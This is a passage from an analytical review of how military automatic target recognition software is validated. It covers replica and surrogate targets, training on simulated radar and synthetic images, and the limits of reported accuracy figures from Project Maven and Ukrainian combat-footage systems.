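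To validate a surrogate, a team compares measurements of it with data on the real system that an intelligence agency has approved. The team must document the differences and explain how they could affect the test. Its leader must be independent of the developer, and the intelligence agency must approve the report. The Navy has traditionally not required validation for targets used only in training, but it does require validation before testers use a target to evaluate equipment.

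For a replica tank, the list of differences might include an engine deck that stays cold and a turret that sits ten centimetres too low. The team might decide that the cold deck makes the replica unsuitable for infrared tests at night, but that the turret's height hardly matters for detection at long range.

Such judgements are less dependable for neural networks than for older equipment. An engineer can work out how a cold deck affects a simple heat seeker, but few would have predicted that networks trained on MSTAR would use the brightness of the grass. It is safer to run the software on the surrogate and on a real example under the same conditions and compare the results. This takes a fair number of images, because even with 100 independent images of each and accuracies near 80 percent, the difference in accuracy has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

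The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, helps obtain real foreign equipment. Testers use it directly or take it apart to design surrogates, according to DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity (TETRA)*, a report on the 2025 fiscal year. The activity itself, which DOT&E runs with the Defense Intelligence Agency, supported 14 validation efforts that year and keeps a database of more than 2,000 surrogates, targets, models and pieces of foreign equipment.

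Where no real example exists, the surrogate can only be as accurate as the intelligence behind it. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.61* (2024) gives the Defense Intelligence Agency final authority over how models and simulations represent foreign forces. A model of a tank that nobody has measured remains an estimate even after the agency approves it. DOT&E's *Threat Representation*, an older guide to writing test plans, tells planners to list major limitations that result from inadequate surrogates, along with plans to reduce them.

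### What stand-ins do well

Despite these problems, some questions are easier to answer with stand-ins than with images from a war. On a test range, testers know the type, position and orientation of every vehicle, including those the software misses. In wartime images, an analyst may overlook the same concealed tank that the software misses, which makes the measured probability of detection too high.

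Stand-ins also allow controlled comparisons, because testers can place the same replica in the open, beside a building and under trees, and repeat each run as often as they need. Sanders and colleagues have put their replicas on remote-controlled platforms, which allows tests that would be too dangerous with a crew. The replicas arrive flat in crates, last several years and have survived desert summers and snow, so a range can afford enough of them to test in many places.

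Twenty replicas in 20 places provide good evidence about the effect of terrain but almost none about differences between T-72s, because all 20 come from the same drawings. Replicas are also better suited to testing detection than identification. Software that cannot find a tank-sized object at the edge of a wood will probably have trouble with a real tank there too, but telling a T-72 from a T-62 depends on details that the replica may lack.

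### Vehicles changed by war

Since 2022, both sides in Ukraine have fitted armoured vehicles with extra armour and with cages and screens against drones. Some Russian tanks have carried sheet-metal shells that cover the turret and much of the hull. Crews also add nets and branches, and keep driving vehicles that are damaged or have lost their side skirts. None of this appears in photographs of peacetime parades or in MSTAR's images from the 1990s.

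If the test set has no modified vehicles, the software could keep scoring 97 percent on it even when vehicles at the front have changed so much that the software no longer recognizes them. Images from early in a war can also become outdated, because crews keep adapting to new weapons.

The effect of such additions on a particular system has to be measured, and the differences between MSTAR's T72s are too small to serve as a guide. Goyette and colleagues made a closer comparison by placing their model T-72 on the back of a model tank transporter. The tank's image changed by 14 percent in pixel difference, more than the 10 percent that separated the T-72 from other vehicles. It still correlated better with the original T-72 image than the other vehicles did, at 86 percent compared with 82. The transporter hid parts of the tank and created new echoes between the two vehicles. Added metal structures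 could do the same, though most are far smaller than a transporter.

Damage also makes it harder to define a correct answer. An analyst counting losses needs a burnt-out T-72 identified as a T-72, but for a weapon meant to hit working tanks, the same detection is a false alarm. Testers have to decide how to treat wrecks before they label the images, since a battlefield may contain many of them.

The Navy requires its testers to revisit a surrogate's validation throughout its life, for example when new intelligence changes the assessment of the threat. To apply the same rule to test images, testers would need a date and a description of the vehicle's equipment for every image, so that they could see which ones no longer match the vehicles in use. Replicas are easier to update, because a workshop with good enough pictures can add a cage to a plastic T-72 long before anyone captures a tank that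 has one.

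## Training on synthetic images and testing on real ones

Adding a drone cage to a 3D computer model of a tank takes even less work than adding one to a plastic replica. A simulator can then compute the caged tank's radar image from every side, which gives an army thousands of labelled images of a vehicle its radar has never recorded. But software trained on such images usually recognises real vehicles less well than simulated ones. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset*, an article on a US Air Force collection, calls the difference between synthetic and real images the "synthetic/measurement gap". Researchers measure its effect by training software on synthetic images and testing it on real ones.

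### From 3D model to radar image

Errors can enter at every step of simulating a radar image. The simulator starts with a 3D model of the vehicle, made of small flat facets, and assigns a material to each one. It places the model on a simulated ground, computes how the radar wave bounces between the surfaces, and adds up the echoes. Finally, it blurs the result to the radar's resolution and adds noise.

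In 2022 Camus and colleagues compared 3D models of the ten MSTAR vehicles, taken from the internet, with photographs of the real ones. The model of the ZIL131 truck was 40 centimetres too long and had no front winch or rear bumper. The model bulldozer's blade was raised, but the real one rested on the ground. The real ZSU-23-4 carried a log on its back, and the simulation treated the log as metal. Such mistakes can change a radar image, even if they would hardly matter in a photograph. For example, the spoilers at the rear of the BTR60 model sat too high and formed a corner, which produced echoes that do not appear in the measured images.

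Calculating the radar wave exactly takes far too long for a large training set, so fast simulators treat the wave as rays that bounce off surfaces like light off a mirror, and calculate the returning echo more carefully only at the last surface each ray meets. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2025) compares two simulators from the French company Scalian DS. MOCEM searches the 3D model for flat plates and for corners made of two or three plates, then calculates each echo from a formula. It accounts for even small parts but leaves out echoes that fit none of its standard shapes. Salsa follows rays through up to five bounces off surfaces of any shape, but its rays can miss small parts.

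To save time, both simulators compute the image as seen from one point in the middle of the flight path. A real radar combines echoes from the whole path, and parts of the vehicle gradually come into view or disappear along the way.

The simulated ground is usually much simpler than real ground. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Segmented Randomization*, found that a uniformly rough simulated surface differs from real clutter in average brightness and graininess. The ground also affects the vehicle's echo, because part of the wave bounces between the ground and the hull before it returns. A perfectly smooth simulated ground makes these echoes too strong and too concentrated in certain directions, whereas rough soil would scatter them.

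The sensor is the easiest part to simulate, since an army knows its own radar. In their 2022 simulations, Camus and colleagues reproduced the MSTAR radar closely, approximated the vehicles, and treated the ground as unknown.

### A data set of matched pairs

The Air Force collection, SAMPLE, contains 1,345 pairs of images of ten vehicles. Each pair has one measured and one simulated image of the same vehicle from the same angle. AFRL released SAMPLE in 2019, when MSTAR was more than 20 years old and researchers could not expect frequent new radar collections.

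Camus and colleagues point out several ways in which SAMPLE makes the task easy. All its azimuth angles lie between 10 and 80 degrees, less than a fifth of the circle. This leaves out views from directly ahead, behind and the side, which may be the hardest. AFRL used 3D models of the exact vehicles in the measured images and adjusted them with the help of notes and photographs from the collection. It also shifted each measured image so that the vehicle was in exactly the same position as in the matching simulated image. Nobody could do that in the field, because choosing the matching image requires knowing what the vehicle is.

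Even so, networks trained only on the simulated half do badly without further measures. Kim and colleagues trained eight networks on simulated images at depression angles of 14 to 16 degrees and tested them on measured images at 17 degrees. Accuracy ranged from 36 to 79 percent. They then added noise to the training images and randomly changed the average brightness and spread of the darker pixels, which are mostly clutter and shadow. This raised the range to between 88 and 95 percent. (They picked the noise level by trying five values, and if the measured test images guided that choice, the scores are a little too high.)

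The changes to the darker pixels alone raised the accuracy of ResNet18, a common network, from 52 to 90 percent. Most of the network's errors therefore seem to have come from the unrealistic background rather than the vehicle, as one would expect when the 3D models are nearly perfect.

In 2021 Inkawhich and colleagues combined several training methods of this kind, averaged the outputs of several networks, and reached almost 95 percent accuracy on SAMPLE's measured images without training on any of them. Camus and colleagues considered the result groundbreaking but doubted that it would hold in less favourable conditions. They made a harder version of SAMPLE by putting the measured vehicles back in their original positions and adding MSTAR images of other BMP2s and T72s, which the 3D models do not match. They also trained networks on MOCEM images of the 3D models from the internet and tested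 them on the standard MSTAR test set, which covers the full circle of viewing angles.

The table compares four training methods. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, and label smoothing trains the network to assign slightly less than full probability to the correct label. Adversarial training alters each training image to increase the network's error as much as possible. "Shifted" means that the vehicle's position in the training images varied by up to five pixels. None of the figures comes from averaging the predictions of several networks.

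| Training method | SAMPLE | Harder SAMPLE | Harder SAMPLE, shifted | Internet models, MSTAR test, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special measures | 63.8% | 33.6% | 38.5% | 43.1% |
| Adversarial training | 76.8% | 39.7% | 47.8% | 54.5% |
| Noise, dropout, label smoothing | 91.1% | 47.9% | 54.8% | 31.4% |
| Noise, dropout, adversarial training | 89.5% | 47.0% | 66.1% | 36.9% |

The best result on the harder version is 66.1 percent. The same method scored 89.5 percent on the original, so changes that any real use would involve lowered its score by 23 points. The figure of almost 95 percent is not a fair comparison because it relied on averaging several networks.

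Differences in position alone account for much of the lost accuracy. The method in the last row lost 42.5 points without shifted training images, and adding them recovered 19 of those points. Some of the remaining loss probably comes from the added vehicles rather than from differences between synthetic and measured images, since networks trained on measured images also lose accuracy on unfamiliar vehicles.

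The last column shows a more troubling problem for anyone choosing a method. Noise, dropout and label smoothing raised accuracy on SAMPLE from 64 to 91 percent, but with the internet models the same combination did worse than no special measures. A developer who relied on SAMPLE would have picked one of the worst methods for the harder task. The developer could not have seen this during training, because all the networks learned the synthetic images easily.

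### Internet models and the MSTAR test

Camus and colleagues did better by varying the simulation itself, which is called domain randomisation. Each time the network received a training image, they randomly changed its resolution, noise, background and the vehicle's position, and deleted some of the brightest points. The aim is to vary the training images enough that real ones fall within their range. Combined with adversarial training, a larger network and averaging the outputs of ten networks, this raised accuracy on MSTAR to 75.3 percent. Accuracy varied widely by vehicle type, from 95.9 percent for the 2S1 to 47.6 percent for the BRDM2.

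They argue that simulation may already be as good as measured data in realistic conditions. Their networks, trained on simulated images, recognised 80 percent of BMP2 images and 77 percent of T72 images, compared with the 68 and 72 percent reported earlier for networks trained on measured images of a single vehicle. But the comparison favours simulation, because the earlier networks used a 2015 design and had only a few hundred training images of each type, compared with 2,160 in the simulated set.

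The number of simulated images matters. In a smaller test with five types, the same method scored 64 percent when trained on 386 images and 79 percent when trained on 2,215.

In the 2025 study, Camus and colleagues used the same 3D models, materials and training method with both simulators. Networks trained on MOCEM images scored 80.6 percent on MSTAR, those trained on Salsa images 86.4 percent, and those trained on both 87.9 percent. The choice of simulator therefore changed the score by almost six points, although both use similar physics. The gain of 1.6 points from combining them is less certain, because in 2022 the score varied by 1.8 points depending on which ten networks the researchers averaged.

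With both simulators, the networks mistook 20.4 percent of T72 images for a T62. Overall accuracy rises to 92.1 percent if the two types are counted as one, which suits a user who needs to know only that the vehicle is a main battle tank. For identifying the exact type, the relevant figure is the 76.1 percent accuracy on the T72.

These networks cannot have learned which patch of grass goes with which vehicle, because their training images did not include MSTAR's grass. In that respect, 88 percent accuracy after training on simulated images is better evidence of recognising vehicles than 99 percent after training on measured ones. But MSTAR is a narrow test, and the researchers knew the radar's resolution and noise in advance. The depression angle in the test was also only one degree below the nearest one in training.

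The team had also worked with the same test images for years, so its methods may have adapted to them. Its single-blind trial is a useful check on this because the people who produced the synthetic images and trained the networks never saw the test data, which came from a different radar and showed different targets from different angles. Camus and colleagues report similar results but give no figures, so outsiders cannot judge how similar.

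### The ground under the vehicle

The results depend heavily on how strongly the simulated ground is assumed to reflect radar. Camus and colleagues had to choose a fixed value for networks trained without domain randomisation. With a value close to MSTAR's real average, the network scored 43.1 percent. With a value about a third as strong, it scored 25.5 percent. An army simulating a country it has never imaged would not know which value to choose. Randomly varying the ground's brightness, along with resolution and noise, gave 50.5 percent, higher than the best fixed value.

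*Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, by the same group, examines reflections between vehicle and ground. The researchers simulated the same 21,600 views over different surfaces, trained separate networks on each set, and tested them on MSTAR.

| Simulated ground in training | Accuracy on MSTAR |
|---|---|
| No reflections between vehicle and ground | 77.9% |
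| Flat ground | 79.4% |
| One of nine rough surfaces | 82.3–86.4% |
| All nine rough surfaces, mixed | 86.5% |

Performance was 8.5 points lower than with the best surface when the simulation left out the reflections, and 7 points lower when it assumed flat ground. Among the rough surfaces, performance varied by up to 4.1 points. The moisture of the simulated soil made little difference.

The vehicle did not have to be simulated very precisely. With rays about ten centimetres apart, accuracy was still 79.5 percent, the same as with rays one centimetre apart over flat ground. The flat-ground score also suggests another explanation for the difference between the two simulators. In the 2025 study, Salsa modelled the ground as a rough 3D surface, while MOCEM represented roughness through material settings. Salsa's score over flat ground is close to MOCEM's 80.6 percent, so MOCEM may have lost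 accuracy because of how it models the ground rather than how it finds the bounces.

Training on a mix of all nine surfaces did no better on MSTAR than training on the best single surface, probably because the real vehicles all stood on similar ground. But a developer without measured images could not have known which surface was best, and using the mix avoids having to choose one.

The researchers had to use simulated test images to show a benefit on varied ground. In these tests, networks trained on one surface lost 3.7 points on average when the surface changed. Networks trained on the mixture of surfaces scored about four points higher than the single-surface networks did on unfamiliar surfaces. But Salsa produced both the training and the test images, so an error in how it simulates rough ground would affect both and would not show up in the score. The researchers altered the test images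 to imitate the difference between simulation and reality, which makes the test harder, but the ground in the images is still simulated.

### Photographs from the web

Armies can find real photographs of many vehicles on the web, so the usual question for optical cameras is how much synthetic images add to a few real ones. Fokkinga and colleagues tested this with their web photographs of 15 types of military vehicle, from the Leopard tank to a Scania truck. They trained a detector on 8 or 24 photographs per type, with or without synthetic images, and tested it on the same 449 real photographs each time.

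The researchers used both rendered and generated synthetic images. For the rendered images, graphics software placed 3D models in varied surroundings and changed the viewpoint, distance and configuration. For the generated images, they adapted FLUX, a public text-to-image model, separately to each vehicle type, using the same 8 or 24 photographs. A language model then wrote new scene descriptions, which FLUX turned into pictures.

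FLUX's images often did not match the viewpoint and concealment described in the prompt. For example, one prompt described a Boxer, a wheeled armoured vehicle, partly behind boulders and seen from the front at an angle, but the image did not match. Fokkinga and colleagues therefore made another set, using outlines from the rendered images to fix the vehicle's shape and position. They call this technique structural guidance. The table gives mAP50, a detection measure that here mainly reflects correct classification.

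| Training images | 8 real per type | 24 real per type |
|---|---|---|
| Rendered only | 26.6 | 26.6 |
| Generated only | 48.8 | 57.7 |
| Real only | 62.9 | 83.1 |
| Real and generated | 70.9 | 85.9 |
| Real and generated with guidance | 76.0 | 88.2 |
| Real and rendered | 77.8 | 87.9 |
| Real, rendered and generated | 79.1 | 88.4 |
| Real, rendered and generated with guidance | 82.7 | 89.3 |

Generated images added 8.0 points when there were 8 real photographs of each type, but 2.8 when there were 24. Rendered images produced by far the worst detector when used alone, yet they helped more than generated ones when added to real photographs, by 14.9 and 4.8 points. Fokkinga and colleagues think this is because the 3D models supply shapes and viewpoints that the few photographs lack, whereas FLUX learned each vehicle from photographs that the detector already has. The performance of a synthetic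 set on its own is therefore a poor guide to how much it will help when added to real photographs.

Structural guidance raised the detector's score by 5.1 points when it was trained on generated images and 8 real photographs per type. With 24 photographs per type, the gain was 2.3 points, little more than the variation between training runs. When the detector was trained only on generated images, guidance lowered the score by 1.9 points. To explain the drop, Fokkinga and colleagues suggest that FLUX tends to produce close-ups from the front, as do photographs of vehicles on the web. Guidance makes the viewpoints more varied, which makes the training images less like the test images.

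That explanation raises a problem with the test. A drone looks down at vehicles from a distance, so the more varied viewpoints might help there even though they brought no clear benefit on the web photographs. A test set from the web can show whether a detector tells a Leopard from an Abrams in a clear close-up, but it is a much weaker test of performance on small, distant or half-hidden vehicles. It can also favour the wrong training images for a sensor that views vehicles differently. The strict measure, mAP50:95, was only 2.4 to 6.6 points lower than mAP50 in the main comparisons, which shows that the vehicles were easy to locate.

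Because the photographs came from the web, two of them may show the same vehicle at the same event, one in training and the other in the test. The developers of FLUX and of the detector's pretrained part also trained them on huge image collections, which may have included some of the test photographs. The test is also small. A plain accuracy of 85 percent on 449 independent images would have a margin of error of about 3.3 points, which is more than the gain from adding generated images to 24 real photographs per type. And the detector needed more real data than the table shows, because Fokkinga and colleagues used another ten real photographs per type to choose the best version of each network.

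According to Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, earlier work at TNO by Heslinga and colleagues found that a large set of simulated vehicles improved a detector trained on a few real images, and that more variation within the simulated set improved it further. Several other studies in the review found that variety helped more than visual realism. This fits the result for the rendered images, which look less real than FLUX's pictures but vary more in viewpoint.

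### Drones in thermal images

Infrared simulation has to reproduce an object's heat as well as its shape. Liiv, Soodla and colleagues (2026), in *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery*, trained detectors to find small drones from the ground with a thermal camera. They made 20,000 synthetic images by placing 3D drones in front of backgrounds generated by FLUX, which they prompted to imitate infrared images. They tested the detectors on 3,000 real thermal images from public collections.

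A large version of the detector RF-DETR scored 46.3 on mAP50:95 when trained on the 20,000 synthetic images and 69.8 when trained on 100 real ones. Training on the synthetic images first and then the real ones gave 71.3. On the more lenient mAP50, the detector scored 88.0 with synthetic images alone and 97.2 with real ones, so after synthetic training it usually found the drones but placed the boxes less exactly. Synthetic images helped some other detectors more, raising the large version of YOLOv13 from 59.3 to 65.6 on mAP50:95.

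Liiv and colleagues also measured how the images differ. Real drones have hot and cool parts, while the synthetic ones look like uniform silhouettes. The strength of brightness changes within the drones varied more than four times as much in the real images as in the synthetic ones. The simulation also left out the automatic contrast stretching that thermal cameras apply to each scene. The settings for this stretching differ between cameras, so even the real collections did not look alike.

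Some of the developers' choices made the synthetic task easier than the real one. They brightened the drones against dark backgrounds to keep them visible, whereas a real drone can fade into the sky. The three synthetic drone models also largely matched the drones in the test. Both choices resemble SAMPLE's use of 3D models of the actual vehicles. Even so, training on the synthetic images alone gave much worse results than training on 100 real ones.

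Adding almost 20,000 colour photographs of birds to the synthetic training set raised RF-DETR's strict score from 46.3 to 52.2, even though it made the training data less similar overall to the real thermal images. Liiv and colleagues suggest that the detector learns finer differences in shape from the birds. But every test image contains a drone and none contains a labelled bird, so the test is poorly suited to showing whether the detector would mistake a bird for a drone.

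The researchers also used the 3,000 test images to choose the best version of most of the detectors, so the scores are somewhat optimistic. They do not claim that the detectors would perform reliably in use, because the test covers too few cameras, drones and weather conditions.

### What a few real images add

A small number of real images can also make a large difference for radar. In *Improving SAR ATR Using Synthetic Data via Transfer Learning*, Raeker, Hill and colleagues trained a network on SAMPLE's simulated images and tested it on MSTAR images of the vehicle types found in both collections. It classified 64.4 percent of them correctly. A network trained on about 45 real images scored 77.2 percent, and one trained on the simulated images and then the real ones scored 90.6 percent.

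In another experiment, with simulated images made to match MSTAR, this order of training roughly halved the number of measured images needed. Simulated images plus 10 percent of the measured training set did as well as 20 percent of the measured set alone. The simulated images helped only slightly when they showed different vehicle types from those in the test.

Raeker and colleagues note that the measured training and test images show the same vehicles on similar ground. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning about that ground and those vehicles, and 45 images from another country might help less. The method also does not always work. In *Graph pretraining approach to utilize synthetic data for SAR ATR*, Parks, Gauch and colleagues (2024) tried two common ways of combining synthetic training with a few measured radar images, and neither solved the problem.

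Nobody knows exactly why so few real images can help so much. Hofmeijer and colleagues suggest that a network trained only on synthetic images relies partly on artefacts of the simulation, such as a texture that appears in no real image, and that a few real examples correct this. They also cite evidence that detectors trained on real images differ from those trained on synthetic images mainly in their later layers, which combine simple features into objects. A few real images may be enough to adjust those layers, while learning the simple features from scratch would take many more.

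In the 2025 study, Camus and colleagues instead consider measured images more useful for adjusting the simulation and checking the finished software than for training it. An army with only 45 images of a new vehicle has to choose how to use them, because images used in training can no longer serve as an independent test. As a test set, 45 independent images would measure an accuracy of 88 percent with a margin of error of about 9.5 points. That is too imprecise to compare two good systems, but precise enough to detect a drop like the one from 91 to 48 percent on the harder version of SAMPLE.

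### Coverage and assumptions

Camus and colleagues call simulation the only viable way to cover the variation in real images. A simulator can produce combinations of conditions that nobody has time to record. According to *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, the simulator Salsa computed 648,000 images in less than four hours on one graphics card.

Hofmeijer and colleagues are more cautious and suggest that it may be impossible to fully close the gap between synthetic and real images. Developers cannot foresee every condition that a sensor will meet, so a wider range of training images may still leave out conditions that matter.

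The results support using simulation to produce training images. Software trained only on images simulated from freely downloadable 3D models recognised almost nine out of ten measured images in MSTAR. That is a strong result for an army with no images of its opponent's vehicles. Adding synthetic images to real ones also usually helped, most of all when there were few real ones.

The evidence that synthetic images can cover the variation in real ones is much weaker, because the radar studies varied little about the vehicle. The MOCEM and Salsa training sets contain one 3D model of each vehicle type, whose turret direction and equipment never change. Most of the variety was in the background, noise and ground. The 2026 study leaves turning turrets, removable fuel tanks and nearby trees for future work.

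The worry about hidden assumptions has more support. Wrong guesses about the ground's roughness lowered accuracy by 7 points, and wrong guesses about its brightness lowered it by almost 18. The researchers could measure these losses only because they had real images to test on. Simulating a tank at the edge of a wood would require more guesses, about leaves, branches and wet soil. Checking whether those guesses are good enough would require measured images of vehicles among trees, which MSTAR lacks because its vehicles were imaged in an open field.

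## Reports from military trials and use

Armies at war film vehicles among trees every day, so measured images of them do exist. The United States and Ukraine have run recognition software on such images, first in trials and then in combat. Outsiders learn the results mainly from officials' remarks, news reports and sellers' announcements, which rarely explain how hits and misses were counted.

### The Air Force test of 2021

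In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a recent test of an experimental target recogniser. The news site Defense One reported his remarks in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The software first performed well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost straight above. Simpson said it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on this data, although its confidence was 90 percent. He blamed the training data rather than the algorithm.

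The 90 percent is the software's confidence in its answers on the new data, not its accuracy before the change. If the software had been well calibrated, its confidence would have been about 25 percent, so it was about 65 percentage points too high. Defense One doesn't report the accuracy before the change, so outsiders can't tell how far it fell.

The confidence might still have been useful. Suppose that of every 100 answers, 25 were right with 99 percent confidence and 75 were wrong with 87 percent. The average confidence would be 90 percent, and an operator who ignored every answer below 95 percent would have seen only right ones. If right and wrong answers had the same confidence, no threshold would have helped. Simpson's two figures don't show whether the confidence differed between right and wrong answers.

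The cause is unclear too, because the sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed together. The angle alone might explain the result. In the controlled tests on ATRNet-STAR, a network trained at a depression angle of 15 degrees was right only 21 percent of the time at 60 degrees. The number of missiles might also explain it. Software trained only on images with one missile might report just its best candidate in each image. With four missiles in every image, it would find a quarter of them even if the new sensor and angle did no harm.

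The Air Force has not published the scoring method, the software's design or the size of the test. The scoring determines whether the missed missiles would count as errors. In the discussion below Slashdot's *An Experimental Target-Recognition AI Mistakenly Thought It Was Succeeding* (2021), one reader suspected that the software had correctly found no match for the single missile, seen at an oblique angle, that it was trained on. The size of the test matters least, because even with only 20 independent images, five right answers would put the true accuracy between 9 and 49 percent, far below 90 percent.

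In 2026 Air Force Times wrote that the software had scored roughly 25 percent "in real conditions", but Defense One had earlier described only a test with data from a second sensor.

### Project Maven's reported accuracy

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 to find objects in drone video. The Maven Smart System grew out of it and is a much larger platform that also combines other intelligence and helps to plan strikes. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the think tank CSIS, the platform helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. That figure measures how fast the staff could work, not how often the image recognition was right.

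Most of what the public knows about target recognition in Project Maven comes from journalists. UAS Vision carried a report on a 2017 trial in the Middle East. In 2024 Bloomberg published a comparison with human analysts, which the Russian state outlet Sputnik quoted in *Project Maven* (2024). The journalist Katrina Manson later interviewed hundreds of people for a book on the programme. Two reviews, *Point, click, destroy* (2026) and Kraus's *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026), give some of the book's figures.

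| Setting | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Middle East, 2017, a few days into the trial | About 60% of objects identified correctly | UAS Vision |
| Same trial, just over a week in, after updates | About 80% | UAS Vision |
| Somalia, early use | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| Afghanistan | 70% success | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Philippines, same models | 30% success | *Point, click, destroy* |
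| Tanks, conditions not stated | About 60%, against 84% for analysts | *Project Maven*, quoting Bloomberg |
| Tanks, snowy day | 30% | *Project Maven*, quoting Bloomberg |
| Ukraine | Ten wrong detections per square kilometre | *Point, click, destroy* |

These figures measure different things, so the results for tanks and for Ukraine may be compatible. If each square kilometre held one tank, software that found 60 percent of the tanks and made ten wrong detections per square kilometre would be right in only about 6 percent of its detections.

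The rise from 60 to 80 percent in 2017 happened while the developers were adapting the software to one place. IBTimes UK quotes the project's director, Jack Shanahan, as saying that a real location might have more scrub, fewer buildings or unfamiliar animals, which was why he considered it so important to refine the algorithm in the first five days of a deployment. The 80 percent figure therefore describes software already partly adapted to local conditions, and some of the gain could be lost if the software were used in another country.

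That seems to have happened between Afghanistan and the Philippines. *Point, click, destroy* attributes the drop to the background behind people, which changed from dusty yellow ground to thick green jungle. Of the field reports, this is the closest match to the change of scene in ATRNet-STAR, and the loss is similarly severe. The evidence is weaker, though, because the review doesn't mention whether the cameras, flying heights and scoring stayed the same.

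The comparison with analysts has gaps too. "Correctly identify a tank" could mean finding a tank, or naming it correctly once someone had found it. It is also unclear from Bloomberg's figures, as Sputnik quotes them, whether people and software saw the same images and how long the analysts had. If both figures are shares of tanks found, the most useful missing fact is how many tanks both missed. An analyst who finds 84 percent and software that finds 60 percent would together find about 94 percent if their misses were independent. If the software found only tanks that the analyst had also found, the total would stay at 84 percent.

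Later reporting has also broadened Bloomberg's figures. In 2026 Air Force Times gave 60 percent as Maven's accuracy for "objects" overall and wrote that it fell below 30 percent in adverse conditions such as bad weather. Bloomberg had given the 60 percent for a tank and the 30 percent for a snowy day. By 2026 the figures were also two years old, and the developers may well have replaced the models behind them. Newer results are hard to obtain because, as Kraus points out, the project has been exempt from freedom of information requests for years and its budget is classified.

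### Stories without a count

Both reviews also describe individual failures and successes. Early Maven software labelled clouds as flying school buses, and in Afghanistan it mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings. Later it had trouble recognising Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. During a raid, however, the software detected someone hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. In another case, an analyst took 40 seconds to spot a shepherd near the target of a planned drone strike. When the team ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second.

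One such incident proves that an error or a success is possible, but nobody can calculate a rate from it without knowing how many images the software processed and how many of its other mistakes went unnoticed. If a system handles 100,000 video streams a month and makes one absurd mistake in every 10,000, it would still produce ten anecdotes a month. There might be none about a system that fails half the time if its users have stopped looking at it. According to Kraus, special operators in Somalia disconnected Maven's first version because they found it useless.

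People also have their own reasons for choosing which stories to tell. Simpson was arguing for better training data, and a developer seeking a contract will prefer the story of the man in the bushes. Still, incidents are a good source of conditions to test, such as a tank without its turret, which few people planning a peacetime data collection would think to photograph.

Some failures in war have little to do with recognition. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials said at least 168 people died. Members of Congress asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target. According to Air Force Times, people briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated intelligence that did not show the school. If so,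 the missile hit the place the planners had chosen, and the mistake was in their records. Lawfare likewise argues that the use of AI was not the problem. The strike doesn't show whether image recognition is reliable.

Claims in the software's favour need the same caution. In August 2021, a US drone strike that did not use Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul. Kraus quotes a member of the Maven team as saying that the civilians would still be alive if the military had put AI on its drone feeds sooner. Nobody has reported testing this claim by running the software on video from the strike.

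### The turn to combat footage

Developers who once had to rely on parade photographs can now train on footage from the war in Ukraine. The Japan Times (2024) reported that by December 2024 the Ukrainian non-profit system OCHI had collected two million hours of video from more than 15,000 drone crews. Ukraine's government has a separate collection, Avengers Labs, which takes most of its material from the army's battle-management system, DELTA. In *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence describes five million annotated frames of tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and drones.

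Ukraine is also giving foreign developers access to its battlefield data. Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*, reports an agreement with Britain in August 2026 and a similar partnership with Germany in April. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, reports that British companies work inside a secure system and can't download the data, which the Ukrainians anonymise and release after a delay.

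The US company Enabled Intelligence sells a labelled collection of more than half a million hours of drone footage from Ukraine, which it announced in June 2026. Its chief executive, Peter Kant, would not disclose the source of the footage, according to DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026).

Russia has its own platform, according to Sputnik's *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026). The Russian state outlet reported in October that the defence ministry was giving developers processed video from drones in combat and that more than 40 organisations had joined. It gave no accuracy figures.

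The length of video footage is a poor measure of how much evidence it provides. At 30 frames a second, five million consecutive frames would last less than two days. Ukraine's frames are far more varied than consecutive footage would be, because they come from tens of thousands of combat flights, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield*. If 20,000 flights supplied 250 frames each, and results within a flight were correlated with a ρ of 0.1, the collection would be equivalent to about 193,000 independent images. At the same ρ, the standard MSTAR test is equivalent to 135. Repeated flights over the same village would lower the 193,000 figure, but chance would still be a minor source of error in a test on such data. The larger risk is that the footage over-represents some vehicles and places and leaves out others.

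### Seventy percent of which targets?

Ukraine's ministry reports that a system trained on the Avengers data detects 70 percent of all enemy targets in real time, by day and night, and processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. The 70 percent figure is the most prominent accuracy figure for software trained on combat footage. The announcement gives no false alarm rate and does not break the results down by weather, season, terrain or concealment. No such breakdown appears to be public for any system trained on combat footage.

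Nobody knows how many enemy targets there are, so the 70 percent must be a share of the targets that people or another system identified. If people identified them by watching the same video, the figure leaves out any targets they missed. For example, suppose 1,000 vehicles were in view and analysts marked 800. If the software found 560 of those and none of the others, it would score 70 percent but would have found only 56 percent of the vehicles in view.

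The figure has also stayed the same while its description changed. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?* traces it to a 2025 ministry report, which gave about 70 percent for "enemy equipment". The 2026 version covers all enemy targets, and the ministry's list of targets includes infantry. Either the software improved enough to cover harder targets at the same rate, or the ministry repeated an old number.

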